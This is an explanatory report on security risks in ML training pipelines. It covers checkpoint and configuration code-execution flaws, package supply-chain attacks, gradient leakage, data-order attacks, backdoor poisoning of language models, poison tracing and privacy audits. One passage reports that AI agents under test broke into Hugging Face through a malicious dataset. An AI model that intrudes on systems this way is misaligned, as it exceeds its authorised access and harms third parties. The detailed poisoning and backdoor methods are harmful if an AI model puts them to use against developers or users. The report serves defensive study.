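Pickle, the traditional Python format for saving checkpoints, stores instructions as well as the numbers a checkpoint should contain. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that pickle saves an object as a small program that rebuilds it, and that loading the file runs this program. Anyone who can alter the file can therefore add instructions that run with the permissions of whoever loads it. *CVE-2025-23298* (Girnus, 2025) describes a flaw of this kind in NVIDIA's Transformers4Rec, a library for recommendation systems. Loading a malicious checkpoint could give an attacker full control of the machine.

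An attacker who can write to the checkpoint storage may get code into any run that restarts from an altered file. A developer's code can also run on an auditor's machine if the auditor opens a checkpoint the developer sent in an unsafe format.

Weights-only formats leave out the instructions. For example, safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, holds only the weights and a block of descriptive text. The program that loads the file already has the code to read an array of numbers, so it doesn't need to execute anything in the file. PyTorch now also loads only weights by default, and it limits the functions that a file can call to an approved list.

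But weights can't be used without a description of the model they belong to, such as the type and size of each layer. Developers often keep this description in a settings file, and some software turns the settings back into code. NVIDIA's NeMo, a framework for building AI models, did this with Hydra, a library that creates the components named in a settings file. NeMo's developers meant the names to refer to parts of a model, but Hydra ran any Python function the file named, with whatever inputs the file supplied. An attacker could therefore write a settings file that ran code before the model loaded.

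This flaw, CVE-2025-23304, seems to have existed since at least 2020. OSV's *CVE-2025-23304* (2025) gives it a severity score of 9.8 and lists data tampering among the possible results. More than 700 models on Hugging Face used NeMo's format in January 2026. As of December 2025, Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 had found no malicious files that exploited the flaw.

The same researchers found a similar flaw in Salesforce's Uni2TS, which works only with safetensors files. The weights were in a safe format, but the settings file next to them could still run code, so a scanner that checked only the weights would have passed the model as safe.

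NVIDIA fixed NeMo in version 2.3.2 with a list of permitted components. NeMo looks up what each name refers to before deciding whether to allow it. Hydra's maintainers used a list of forbidden functions, which is weaker because an attacker can bypass it by referring to the same function under another name.

Datasets can also contain code that runs when they are processed. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset. The dataset's configuration contained a template, and a Hugging Face machine that processed datasets executed code in it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and said the company had verified that its published packages were clean. The agents did read some data. According to the security company Elastic, Hugging Face later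 said that the only customer content involved was solutions to cybersecurity exercises, in five datasets.

### Defences and what they cost

A developer can move diagnostics out of the training process. A short, fixed piece of code copies the gradients or weights, and a separate program analyses the copies. If that program has its own account with no permission to write to the run, a faulty or malicious diagnostic can produce a wrong chart but can't change the model.

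Copying takes time and memory. For a model with 7 billion weights, one copy of the gradient takes 14 GB at two bytes per value. Copying it only every 1,000 steps adds little overhead, but the diagnostic then misses whatever happens in between. Any copies of the weights also give a thief another place to steal them from. Some useful tools, such as those that shrink large gradients, have to change the training run, so they must operate inside it.

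Code review is the most direct defence against altered loss functions and hooks. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge that a careful reader could find their attack in the source code. But the automated tests in the three popular PyTorch libraries they examined checked only that the loss had the right shape, not that it had the correct value. A better test would run the loss function on a few examples with known loss values, although malicious code that activates only late in training could still pass. Thorough review takes skilled people's time and delays every change. It also depends on reviewers' accounts being secure. The LiteLLM attacker approved the malicious release from a hijacked account.

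A digital signature can show where a package came from. PyPI supports signed statements that link a release to the project's usual publishing process, and a release that an attacker uploaded directly would lack one. A missing statement would not have exposed the malicious Lightning versions, because the genuine `lightning` releases had no signed statements either. Someone also has to check the details. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the build records for its container image named a source repository whose name differed from the real one by one hyphen.

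Teams can also avoid installing new code automatically. A lock file lists the exact version and hash of every package, so the installer rejects anything else. When attackers compromised LiteLLM for the first time, in March 2026, users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times in about two and a half hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching whatever version was latest. PyPI's staff also recommend a cooldown, in which the installer ignores any release less than, say, three days old. That would have protected teams from both LiteLLM attacks and the Lightning one, since PyPI removed the packages within hours. But a cooldown also delays urgent security fixes unless the team makes an exception for them, and it would give little protection if everyone waited and nobody examined new releases in the meantime.

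New projects can adopt safe file formats with little work. Older projects have to convert their checkpoints and write code to rebuild anything that pickle used to restore automatically. Teams that keep a list of permitted components have to update it whenever a researcher invents a new type of layer. If a team has to open an untrusted checkpoint in an old format, it can do so on a temporary machine with no credentials or network connection and export only the weights. This takes extra work but limits what malicious code can reach.

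A comparison run tests whether the diagnostics have changed the training. The developer starts two short runs from the same checkpoint with the same data and random seed, one with diagnostics on and one with them off, and compares the resulting weights. In the two-weight example, the second weight would differ by 0.1 after a single step, which is far more than a rounding error. Repeating 1% of a run's steps adds about 1% to its computation. The developer must either make the calculations repeatable, which can slow training down, or decide how much difference to attribute to hardware. Auditors use a related technique, replay, to check a developer's record.

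A comparison run can't detect tampering that is present in both runs, such as an altered loss function unrelated to the diagnostics. It can also miss tampering that starts late. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained an image model from scratch, their code did nothing until the loss fell below 2, to save computing time. A comparison of the first thousand steps would miss a malicious hook that waited in the same way, so the developer would need to repeat the test from later checkpoints.

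## What training records reveal, and how that helps or exposes a poisoner

A team that saves gradients, losses and data order to catch faults also saves information about its training data. Someone who steals these records may be able to work out what an example contained, or whether the dataset included a particular person's data. Someone planning to poison the data can study the records for weak points. But investigators need some of the same records to find out which data corrupted a model.

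### Recovering an input from a gradient

The simplest leak comes from a linear layer, which multiplies its input by weights and adds a constant called the bias. One output of such a layer is $z = w \cdot x + b$. If $\delta$ stands for how fast the loss rises with $z$, the gradients for a single example are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = \delta\, x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = \delta$$

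Dividing the gradient for a row of weights by the gradient for the matching bias gives the input. For example, if a log holds gradients of (1.0, −0.5) for the weights and 0.5 for the bias, the input was (2, −1). Someone who steals the log can do this with any row that has a non-zero bias gradient, without the model or the dataset.

Averaging the gradient over a batch makes individual inputs harder to recover. If the batch has a second input, (0, 3), with the same $\delta$ of 0.5, the averaged gradients are (0.5, 0.5) for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient then gives (1, 1), which is halfway between the two inputs.

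But averaging doesn't always hide an input. Many networks contain units that switch off for some inputs, and a unit's gradient is zero for any input that switches it off. If the second example switches this unit off, the averages become (0.5, −0.25) and 0.25, and dividing them gives (2, −1) again.

Depth also protects the data somewhat. The division recovers only the layer's input, which for the tenth layer is the output of the ninth, so the thief would still have to work backwards from that output to the original example.

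In 2019 Zhu, Liu and Han published *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, an attack on whole networks that doesn't depend on one convenient layer. The thief needs the model's weights as well as the recorded gradient $g$. They start with a random input $x'$ and label $y'$, compute the gradient that these would produce, and keep adjusting both to bring it closer to the recorded one:

$$\min_{x',\,y'} \; \big\| \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y'\big) - g \big\|^2$$

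The attack could reproduce images pixel by pixel and text word by word from small batches. Large batches are harder to reconstruct because many different sets of examples can produce nearly the same gradient, as Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues point out in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021).

The risk is greatest in federated learning, in which several organisations or devices ("clients") train one model together. Each client keeps its data and sends only model updates to a central server. According to *Development-time threats*, guidance from the non-profit security organisation OWASP, a dishonest server can extract a client's data by manipulating the weights it sends out and comparing them with what comes back. OWASP concludes that federated learning doesn't sufficiently protect clients from the server, and that they need further measures such as added noise.

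Ordinary training logs usually hold too little information for an attacker to reconstruct training data. A histogram of gradient values, for instance, doesn't record which parameter each value belongs to, so an attacker can't match a weight's gradient with the gradient of its bias. Full copies of the gradient, such as those a team sends to a separate diagnostic program, are more dangerous. Even these would probably reveal few individual documents from a large language model's training run, because one batch can contain millions of words.

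Closely spaced checkpoints can also reveal gradients. With plain gradient descent, someone who steals checkpoints from two consecutive steps can divide the change in a weight by the learning rate to get the size of its gradient. Developers normally save checkpoints many steps apart, so the difference between two of them combines the updates from many batches.

### Loss traces and membership inference

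Sometimes a thief only needs to know that a record was in the training data. Working out whether it was is called membership inference. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with one disease, learning that the dataset included a particular person reveals that person's diagnosis.

These attacks rely on a model's tendency to have a lower loss on examples it trained on than on similar new ones. The strongest attacks use shadow models, which the attacker trains with and without certain records to learn how including a record affects a model's outputs. An attack may need hundreds of shadow models, each taking as much compute to train as the original model.

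Training records give an attacker more information about which examples a model was trained on. An attacker who has the checkpoints can compute a record's loss at every stage of training instead of only at the end. If the developer logged each example's loss next to its name or file path, an attacker who steals the log doesn't have to infer which examples were used, because the log already lists them.

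Developers can use the same losses to find the people whose privacy is most at risk. In *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024) saved every example's loss once per epoch and computed the interquartile range of those losses, the spread of the middle half of the values. They expected unusual examples to take longer to learn and to be the ones the model memorizes.

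Suppose an ordinary photo has losses of 2.3, 0.5, 0.2 and then 0.1 for five more epochs. Its losses have an interquartile range of 0.25. An odd photo might have losses of 2.3, 2.2, 2.0, 1.6, 1.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, with an interquartile range of 1.7. Both photos end with a loss of 0.1, so comparing their final losses wouldn't distinguish them.

Pollock and colleagues tested the method on three sets of small images, using three image-recognition models. To learn which examples were really exposed, they ran LiRA, a leading attack that uses shadow models. They counted an example as exposed if LiRA identified it as training data at a threshold that wrongly flags only one in a thousand examples from outside the training set.

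In the main experiment, on the CIFAR-10 images, LiRA exposed 2,435 examples, about a tenth of the training set. These included 92% of the 250 examples with the widest range of losses, compared with about 10% for a random choice. Ranking examples by their range of losses needed no extra training, and it worked better than using the final loss, the size of the gradient, or a lower-compute attack with two shadow models.

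The top 250 could include at most about a tenth of the exposed examples, so a developer who removed only those 250 would leave most of the exposed examples in the data. The method also requires repeated passes through the data, but large language models are often trained on most documents only once, which gives a single loss per document and no range to compute.

A developer who uses this method can rank the examples when the run ends, remove the most exposed ones or retrain with a formal privacy method, and then delete the losses. If they need the losses again, they can recompute them from the checkpoints and the dataset.

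### Attacks that change the data order

An attacker who controls the order of the training examples can damage a model without altering any of them. To see why order matters, take two batches, A and B, with gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$ at the starting weights. After a step on A and then a step on B, the weights are approximately

$$\theta - \eta\,(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2 H_B\, g_A$$

where $H_B$ describes how B's gradient changes as the weights move. Swapping the batches leaves the first two terms alone but turns the last into $\eta^2 H_A\, g_B$.

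For example, suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and a learning rate of 0.1. Batch A has the loss $(\theta-1)^2$ and batch B has the loss $2(\theta+1)^2$. Training on A first leaves the weight at −0.28, and training on B first leaves it at −0.12. An attacker can build up such differences over thousands of steps.

In the attack described by Shumailov and colleagues, the attacker watches the batches during the first epoch and trains a small separate model on them. The attacker then ranks the examples by this model's losses and feeds them to the real model in a harmful order, such as easiest first. The attack code could sit in the operating system, the disk, the storage system or the program that draws the batches.

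Changing only the order of whole batches lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 91% to between 78% and 80%, but did almost no harm to a model that classified news articles. Moving individual examples between batches did much more damage, reducing the image models' accuracy to the level of random guessing. An attack during a single epoch could set a model back for more than 90 epochs.

The attacker can also plant a backdoor using only genuine examples. They compute the gradient a batch of poisoned images would produce, then search the real dataset for images that produce a similar one. Clean images can replace poisoned ones because different batches can produce similar gradients, which is also why it is hard to reconstruct a large batch from its gradient.

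Shumailov and colleagues tested this with one attacker who could read the model's weights and another who saw only the batches. The table shows the percentage of images with the trigger that the model put in the attacker's chosen class. Chance would give about 10%.

| Trigger | Batch size | Attacker reads the model | Attacker sees only the batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag-like pattern | 32 | 91% | 56% |
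| Flag-like pattern | 64 | 77% | 49% |
| Flag-like pattern | 128 | 69% | 68% |
| Nine white lines | 32 | 34% | 18% |
| Nine white lines | 64 | 25% | 17% |
| Nine white lines | 128 | 22% | 16% |

Reading the model helped a lot with small batches, but made almost no difference for the flag at the largest batch size. The flag results varied widely between target classes, with standard deviations of 13 to 23 points, so the exact gaps are uncertain. The flag pattern affected 30% of the image, so it is a conspicuous trigger.

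An audit of the dataset would find nothing wrong after such an attack. A saved random seed might not help either, because code in the storage system can deliver the wrong examples while the seed stays correct, so the developer has to record which examples actually reached the model. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness in their batches came from, and committing to the order before training would make that easier to check.

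### What a poisoner gains from inside knowledge

The attacker in these experiments could rearrange the data. Someone who can only read the training record, and perhaps publish web pages that a developer will collect, has less control. But they may not need the record, since poisoning a language model can take very few documents.

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which reported the largest experiments on this question up to that time. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each run's data. Each poisoned document began with a piece of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random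 word fragments. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, yet needed no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

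Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. They continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, varying how many poisoned examples went into a batch and how often such batches appeared. The total number of poisoned examples mattered most. Packing many into one batch made the attack slightly less efficient, perhaps because the model then took fewer steps on poisoned data.

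They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

These results suggest that knowing the data order and the random seed would help this kind of attacker very little. A seed might let them work out when the model will see their documents, but the attack already worked with documents at random positions. Late positions might help a little, because further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor. The rate of decline differed between the three cases that Souly and colleagues tracked, and they drew no firm conclusion from the difference.

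Data filters are probably more worth hiding. Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, so their attack did not have to get past a filter. If a filter discards 90% of an attacker's pages at random, the attacker can publish 2,500 pages to get about 250 through. But if it discards everything that resembles those pages, publishing more won't help. An attacker with a copy of the filter could test drafts privately until one passed.

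Influence scores, which estimate how much each training example affects a given output, could also help an attacker by showing which parts of the data affect it most. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack of this kind on a malware detector, in which the attacker finds the 128 features that matter most in marking a program as safe, then uses them as the trigger.

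Access to weights can matter even more. Shan and colleagues also tested Bullseye Polytope, an attack that makes tiny changes to images so that the model confuses them with a chosen target. It works well only if the attacker has the pretrained network the victim builds on. A company that fine-tunes a private model would therefore lose some protection if a thief copied its starting checkpoint.

Keeping the details of a run secret protects against some poisoners, but it is a poor main defence against someone who needs only 250 documents and can publish more. Refusing to record the data order adds little protection and leaves the developer without the means to detect an ordering attack. Restricting access to filters and weights makes more sense.

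The 250-document result also has limits. The largest model tested was small compared with the leading commercial ones, and the backdoors made models write gibberish or switch languages, which is simpler than, say, inserting subtle flaws into computer code. The experiments measured these two backdoors during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, so they don't show how much of either would survive the instruction and safety training that companies add before release.

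### Tracing a bad model back to its data

If poisoning takes few resources and is hard to prevent, developers need a way to investigate it afterwards. Shan and colleagues built a tool that starts from one suspicious mistake, such as a stop sign that the model labelled as a speed limit sign, and looks for the training examples responsible. It needs the finished model, the full training dataset, the misclassified input and the model's wrong answer. It doesn't need saved gradients, loss traces or intermediate checkpoints.

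The tool sorts the training examples into two groups according to how each would affect the weights. It then adjusts the model to "unlearn" one group and tests the suspicious input again. If the group is innocent, the model should remain at least as confident in its wrong answer:

$$\ell\big(F(x_a),\,y_a\big) \;\ge\; \ell\big(F^-(x_a),\,y_a\big)$$

Here $x_a$ is the suspicious input, $y_a$ is the wrong answer, $F$ is the original model and $F^-$ is the model after unlearning. The tool sets the innocent group aside, splits what remains and repeats the test until it can't remove any more.

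In one experiment, the loss on the wrong answer started at 0.09. It fell to 0.02 when the tool unlearned clean examples and rose to 6.91 when it unlearned poisoned ones, so the two cases were easy to tell apart.

Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, the tracing tool found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples, and at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. A search took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one graphics processor. The tool also worked where older defences failed. In a face recognition system with a pair of glasses as the trigger, it found 97.1% of the poisoned photos, while Neural Cleanse found none.

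Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who could read all the training data, the model's design and settings, and the tracing method. These attackers could make tracing less accurate, but mostly by weakening their own attack. In one test, they added 10,000 decoy images to confuse the sorting. The share of correct accusations fell from 99.8% to 94.1%, while the attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 21.0%. In these tests, letting an attacker read the records harmed the investigation less than losing the training data would have.

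After finding poisoned examples, a developer still needs a trustworthy record of where each one came from to identify who supplied it. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker might craft a mistake that makes the tool blame an innocent supplier, and they want a person to confirm any accusation. The developer also has to keep the data itself. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses, and OWASP notes that the content at an address can change or disappear. A saved hash would show that a page had changed, but it couldn't restore the version the model was trained on.

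These results may not carry over to large language models. The largest dataset in the study had 2.6 million images, and several of the attacks poisoned 10% of the training data. Finding 250 poisoned documents in 260 billion tokens (words or word fragments) is much harder, and the method has to compute a gradient for every training example.

Federated learning requires different records, because the server never sees the clients' data. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, save the shared model and every client's update in selected rounds. When someone later finds a suspicious mistake, they give client $i$ the score

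$$s_i = -\sum_{t} \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x,\,y;\,w_t)^{\top} g_t^{(i)}$$

where $t$ runs over the saved rounds in which the client took part, $w_t$ is the shared model, $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate and $g_t^{(i)}$ is the client's update. The score is high if the client's updates tended to make the mistake more likely.

An honest client can also score highly. If the model mistook a truck for a bird, a client with thousands of genuine bird photos will have pushed the model towards "bird". Jia and colleagues therefore compute a second score with an unrelated input. The honest client scores highly on both, but a malicious client scores highly only on the input the attacker wanted the model to get wrong.

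In tests with up to 100 clients, 20% of them malicious, the method correctly classified at least 95% of clients in every main experiment. On CIFAR-10, saving ten rounds gave 97% accuracy, with about 4% of honest clients wrongly classified as malicious. Saving either 50 or 150 rounds gave 100% accuracy, and 150 rounds took 15.22 GB of storage.

Clients that attacked in one round out of ten were harder to trace, but their attack succeeded only 12% of the time. A client that knew which rounds the server saves might do better by behaving honestly in just those rounds. The server could counter this by choosing the rounds at random after the updates have arrived.

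To identify malicious clients, Jia and colleagues' method requires the server to store client updates. A thief could use those updates to reconstruct an honest client's data, so federated learning participants would prefer the server to delete them.

### Protecting the records without losing the evidence

The main ways to protect training records differ in what they take away from an investigator:

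| Defence | What it keeps from a thief | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Details of single examples or clients | The link between an update and its sender |
| Added noise | Exact gradients and losses | Small differences and exact comparisons |
| Short retention | Everything past the time limit | Evidence about attacks that come to light late |
| Encryption with split keys | Everything, unless enough key holders cooperate | Time, or all the records if too many keys are lost |
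| Delayed release | Current information about a live run | Early warning, for investigators who rely on the release |

Aggregation means storing only sums or averages. In federated learning, this would rule out Jia and colleagues' method, which needs each client's separate update. Investigators lose much less when one company holds all the data, because they can recompute an example's loss or gradient from the dataset and a checkpoint. Such a company can log only averages and focus on protecting the dataset and checkpoints.

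A developer can add noise to the log or to the training itself. Noise in the log hides exact values but doesn't reduce what the model has memorized. If the system draws fresh noise each time someone opens the log, a thief can open it many times and average the noise away. Adding noise during training can limit memorization. The usual method, DP-SGD, caps each example's gradient so that no single example can move the weights very far, then adds noise. This tends to make the model less accurate, but the developer can still keep an exact record of the noisy run.

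A developer who deletes everything after 30 days may have nothing left to examine when someone finally uses a backdoor's trigger. Keeping fewer records for longer is often better. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, keeping records from 50 rounds instead of 150 would have cut storage to about 5 GB and left the results unchanged. Developers can delete per-example losses early, but they should keep the training data and the record of its sources longest.

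Splitting the decryption key keeps any one person from opening the archive. For example, a company could divide the key among five people, including one outside the company, and require any three of them to cooperate. The training machines need only a public key, which can encrypt records but not decrypt them, so a later intruder can't read what the machines have already stored. This arrangement suits records that investigators seldom need. It gives no protection while investigators have the archive open, and it doesn't stop an intruder from copying new data before the machine encrypts it.

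Delayed release applies to records that a developer means to publish or share widely. Once a run is finished, its data order can't help anyone steer it, but the developer may use a filter again for the next model, and an attacker could study the published version in the meantime. Delay also does little for privacy, since a medical record is usually just as sensitive a year later.

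## Audit data and diagnostic results that feed back into training

Some audits add test examples to the training data, and some diagnostics determine what a model trains on next. Anyone who can tamper with those examples or the diagnostic results can change what the model learns. They effectively have write access to the model, even if everyone involved thinks of the audits and diagnostics as measurement.

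### The privacy-audit bound

A company that trains on sensitive data may promise differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one training example can affect the finished model. DP-SGD, a training method that adds noise, has a proof of such a limit, but the proof or the code may contain a mistake. To check, an auditor can insert a canary, an artificial training example, and test whether the finished model shows signs of having trained on it.

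Formally, a training method $M$ is differentially private with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example, and any set $O$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. Let $D$ contain the canary and $D'$ lack it, and let $O$ be all the models that would lead the auditor to report the canary. The probability on the left is then the true positive rate (TPR), and the one on the right is the false positive rate (FPR). Subtracting $\delta$, dividing by the FPR and taking the logarithm gives

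$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose the auditor detects the canary in 20% of the runs that used it and wrongly reports it in 1% of the runs that didn't. With $\delta$ near zero, $\varepsilon$ is at least ln(0.20/0.01), or about 3.0. If the company claimed an $\varepsilon$ of 1, its proof or its code contains an error, because an $\varepsilon$ of 1 limits the detection rate to at most 2.7% at that false positive rate.

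The auditor has to estimate both rates from a limited number of runs. If the figures above came from 500 runs of each kind, the auditor could claim with 99% confidence only that $\varepsilon$ is at least about 1.7. Even a test that made no mistakes in 500 runs of each kind would support a bound of only 4.54, according to *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020). A low result may mean either that the model leaks little or that the auditor used a weak attack.

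### Poisoning as an audit tool

Jagielski and colleagues built their canaries as a poisoning attack. They replaced one to eight training examples with copies of a single unusual point, then tested whether the model had learned it. Ordinary backdoor examples worked badly because they rely on large gradients, which DP-SGD clips. The researchers instead looked for the direction in which the real data varies least, because even a small change in that direction is noticeable.

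Each measurement used 1,000 trained models to choose a detection threshold and another 1,000 to estimate the two rates. On a set of shopping records, where the theoretical limit was 4, the poisoning attack gave a lower bound of 0.46, while a standard membership inference attack gave 0.04. That is a big improvement, but the theoretical limit was still almost nine times higher than the measured bound.

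Random starting weights accounted for some of the gap in their tests on clothing images. With the same theoretical limit of 4, one version of the audit measured 0.75 when every run began from identical weights and 0.20 when the starting weights were random, as they ordinarily are. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) chose the starting weights to make leakage as visible as possible. Against a theoretical limit of 10, they measured 7.21 and 6.95 on 1,000-record samples of two image datasets, and 6.48 and 4.96 on the full datasets. So an auditor who can set the starting weights gets a much better measurement. If the company then uses that model, the auditor has also had a second way to alter it.

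### Audits that need one training run

Nobody will train a large language model 2,000 times to audit it. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, showed how to replace many runs with many canaries. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains once, and then guesses how the coins fell, skipping the doubtful cases. If $\delta$ is zero, differential privacy limits the average share of correct guesses to

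$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

For an $\varepsilon$ of 1, this is 73%. In 1,000 guesses, the auditor should then get at most about 731 right, give or take 14, so a score of 800 would be strong evidence against the company's claim.

Steinke and colleagues used 5,000 canaries in a run on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. For theoretical limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8, they measured lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. The audit slightly reduced the model's accuracy, from 78% to 76% at the limit of 8.

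These canaries were artificial gradients that the auditor inserted directly into the updates while also seeing the weights at every step. This access is closer to running code inside the training process than to adding data. An auditor who could only add images and look at the final model got weaker results, which weakened further as the amount of ordinary training data grew.

Adding more canaries doesn't necessarily help. Steinke and colleagues suggest that a model may not have the capacity to memorize them all. *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026) explains that canaries can also interfere with each other. If two canaries are similar, training on one lowers the loss on the other, and the auditor wrongly guesses that both were in the data. The paper's method picks canaries that strongly affect their own loss but barely affect the others'. On small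 image models, it gave higher leakage estimates than earlier one-run methods.

For language models, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, generated canaries by prompting a model to write text in the style of the private data, with the randomness of its word choices turned up. The results are odd enough to stand out but still mostly grammatical. The researchers fine-tuned a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters on emails from the energy company Enron, with 3,000 canaries mixed in and another 3,000 held back for comparison. They scored each canary $c$ by how much more likely the text had become during fine-tuning:

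$$s(c) = \log \Pr(c \mid \theta_{\text{after}}) - \log \Pr(c \mid \theta_{\text{before}})$$

These canaries produced a stronger signal than earlier designs in models fine-tuned with LoRA, a common technique that trains only a small set of added weights. Mitchell and colleagues argue that such text is coherent enough not to disturb what the model is meant to learn. That sounds reasonable for fine-tuning on emails, but the two-point drop on CIFAR-10 is a reason to measure the effect each time.

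Traces of a canary can also spread beyond the model that trained on it. Companies sometimes fine-tune a model on private data, have it write synthetic examples and share only those. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned a second model on the synthetic text and could still use it to detect the original canaries. A backdoor planted among the canaries might spread the same way, although they didn't test this.

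### What an attacker could do with permission to insert canaries

In *Truth Serum* (2022), Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues showed that poisoned examples can make a model leak more about other people's data. An attacker who suspects that a certain record is in the training set adds copies of it with the wrong label. If the genuine record is there, the model has to memorize it as an exception to the mislabelled copies, which makes its presence easier to detect from the model's outputs. Poisoning less than 0.1% of the data made inference attacks 10 to 100 times more effective.

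Anyone with permission to insert audit data could carry out the same attack. Steinke and colleagues used mislabelled images as one of their canary types, so a legitimate canary and a *Truth Serum* example may look alike. But the attacker's example copies somebody's real record, so a developer can compare each proposed canary with the real data and reject close matches. It is safer still if the person who writes the canaries never sees the real data. Mitchell and colleagues' method allows this because it requires knowing only the data's format.

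Differential privacy limits this attack because the guarantee holds for every dataset, including a poisoned one. If $\varepsilon$ really is 1, no canary can push the leakage about another person's record above the limit that $\varepsilon$ sets. The guarantee is much less useful against a backdoor made from many examples, because for $k$ examples the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ in the definition becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Even with a strict $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the factor for 250 poisoned documents is $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

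### Watermarks that prove ownership of data

A publisher who suspects that companies train on its articles can use canaries to check without the companies' permission. *Proving Membership in LLM Pretraining Data via Data Watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) describes a method in which the publisher generates many random character sequences, picks one at random and adds it to every document before publication. Later, the publisher compares a model's loss on the chosen sequence with its loss on the unused ones. If the model had not trained on the documents, the chosen sequence would have a one in a thousand chance of having the lowest loss among 1,000 sequences.

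This method uses the same steps as a privacy audit, with inserted examples, held-back examples and a statistical test, but here a successful detection is evidence of copying. It works only if the text is repeated in the training data. In BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, researchers could reliably detect random-looking strings that appeared at least 90 times.

Papernot thinks it is harder to watermark a model reliably than to remove a backdoor from one, because the defender has to commit to a watermark before the attacker looks for ways to remove it. The same reasoning seems to apply to watermarks in training data. A developer who filters out strange repeated strings to protect against poisoning will also delete many watermarks, even without meaning to hide anything.

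### Diagnostics that choose the data

Developers also use measurements to decide what a model should learn from. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues proposed one such method in 2022. It first trains a small model on a separate set of held-out data, then gives each candidate example the score

$$\text{score}(x) = \ell_{\text{current}}(x) - \ell_{\text{held-out}}(x)$$

where the two terms are the example's losses under the model in training and under the small model. The run trains on the examples with the highest scores. A garbled document has a high loss under both models, so its score is low and the run skips it. On a large set of clothing images from the web, the method needed 18 times fewer steps than training on examples at random.

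The held-out data therefore affects what the main model learns. Suppose a poisoned document has a loss of 3.0 under the main model and 2.8 under the small one. Its score is the difference, 0.2, so it ranks below a useful document with losses of 1.5 and 0.4, which scores 1.1. If the attacker can get similar documents into the held-out set, the small model learns them, and its loss on the poisoned document might fall to 0.3. The score would then rise to 2.7, and the run would select the poisoned document over the useful one.

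A filter that discards the documents with the highest loss, on the assumption that they are junk, would keep fluent poisoned text and might throw away genuine text in a rare language. An early-stopping program ends a run when validation loss stops improving and keeps the best checkpoint. Someone who can send it false validation losses could end a run too soon, keep it going until the budget is gone, or choose which checkpoint the company releases.

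### User feedback as training data

Companies that run chatbots log which answers users liked, and some later train on those logs. Any user can add to these logs. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only type prompts and vote answers up or down. The attacker can't edit an answer, so the model has to produce a false statement before the attacker can upvote it.

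In one test, the attacker tried to teach a model that an invented animal called a wag exists. The prompt told the model to flip a coin, then either describe the wag as an African jungle animal or state that no such species exists. The attacker upvoted the first answer and downvoted the second. The coin flip made both answers likely, which is when votes change a model most. An attacker can't upvote a false answer the model never gives, and upvoting one it always gives changes little.

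Hillel and colleagues simulated a log of 2,000 items, 10% of them from the attacker, and used it to train Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Before this training, the model picked the false answer to multiple-choice questions 5% of the time. This rose to 51% with the coin-flip prompt alone and to 65% when the attacker also added the question "What is a Wag?" Scores on a general knowledge test stayed at about 60%, so a company that checked only general ability would have missed the change.

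Poisoning with false financial news worked even better, raising the rate at which the model chose the false answer from 34% to 80.7%. The number of poisoned items mattered more than their share of the data, much as in the 250-document study. With 100 poisoned items among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false answer 73% of the time.

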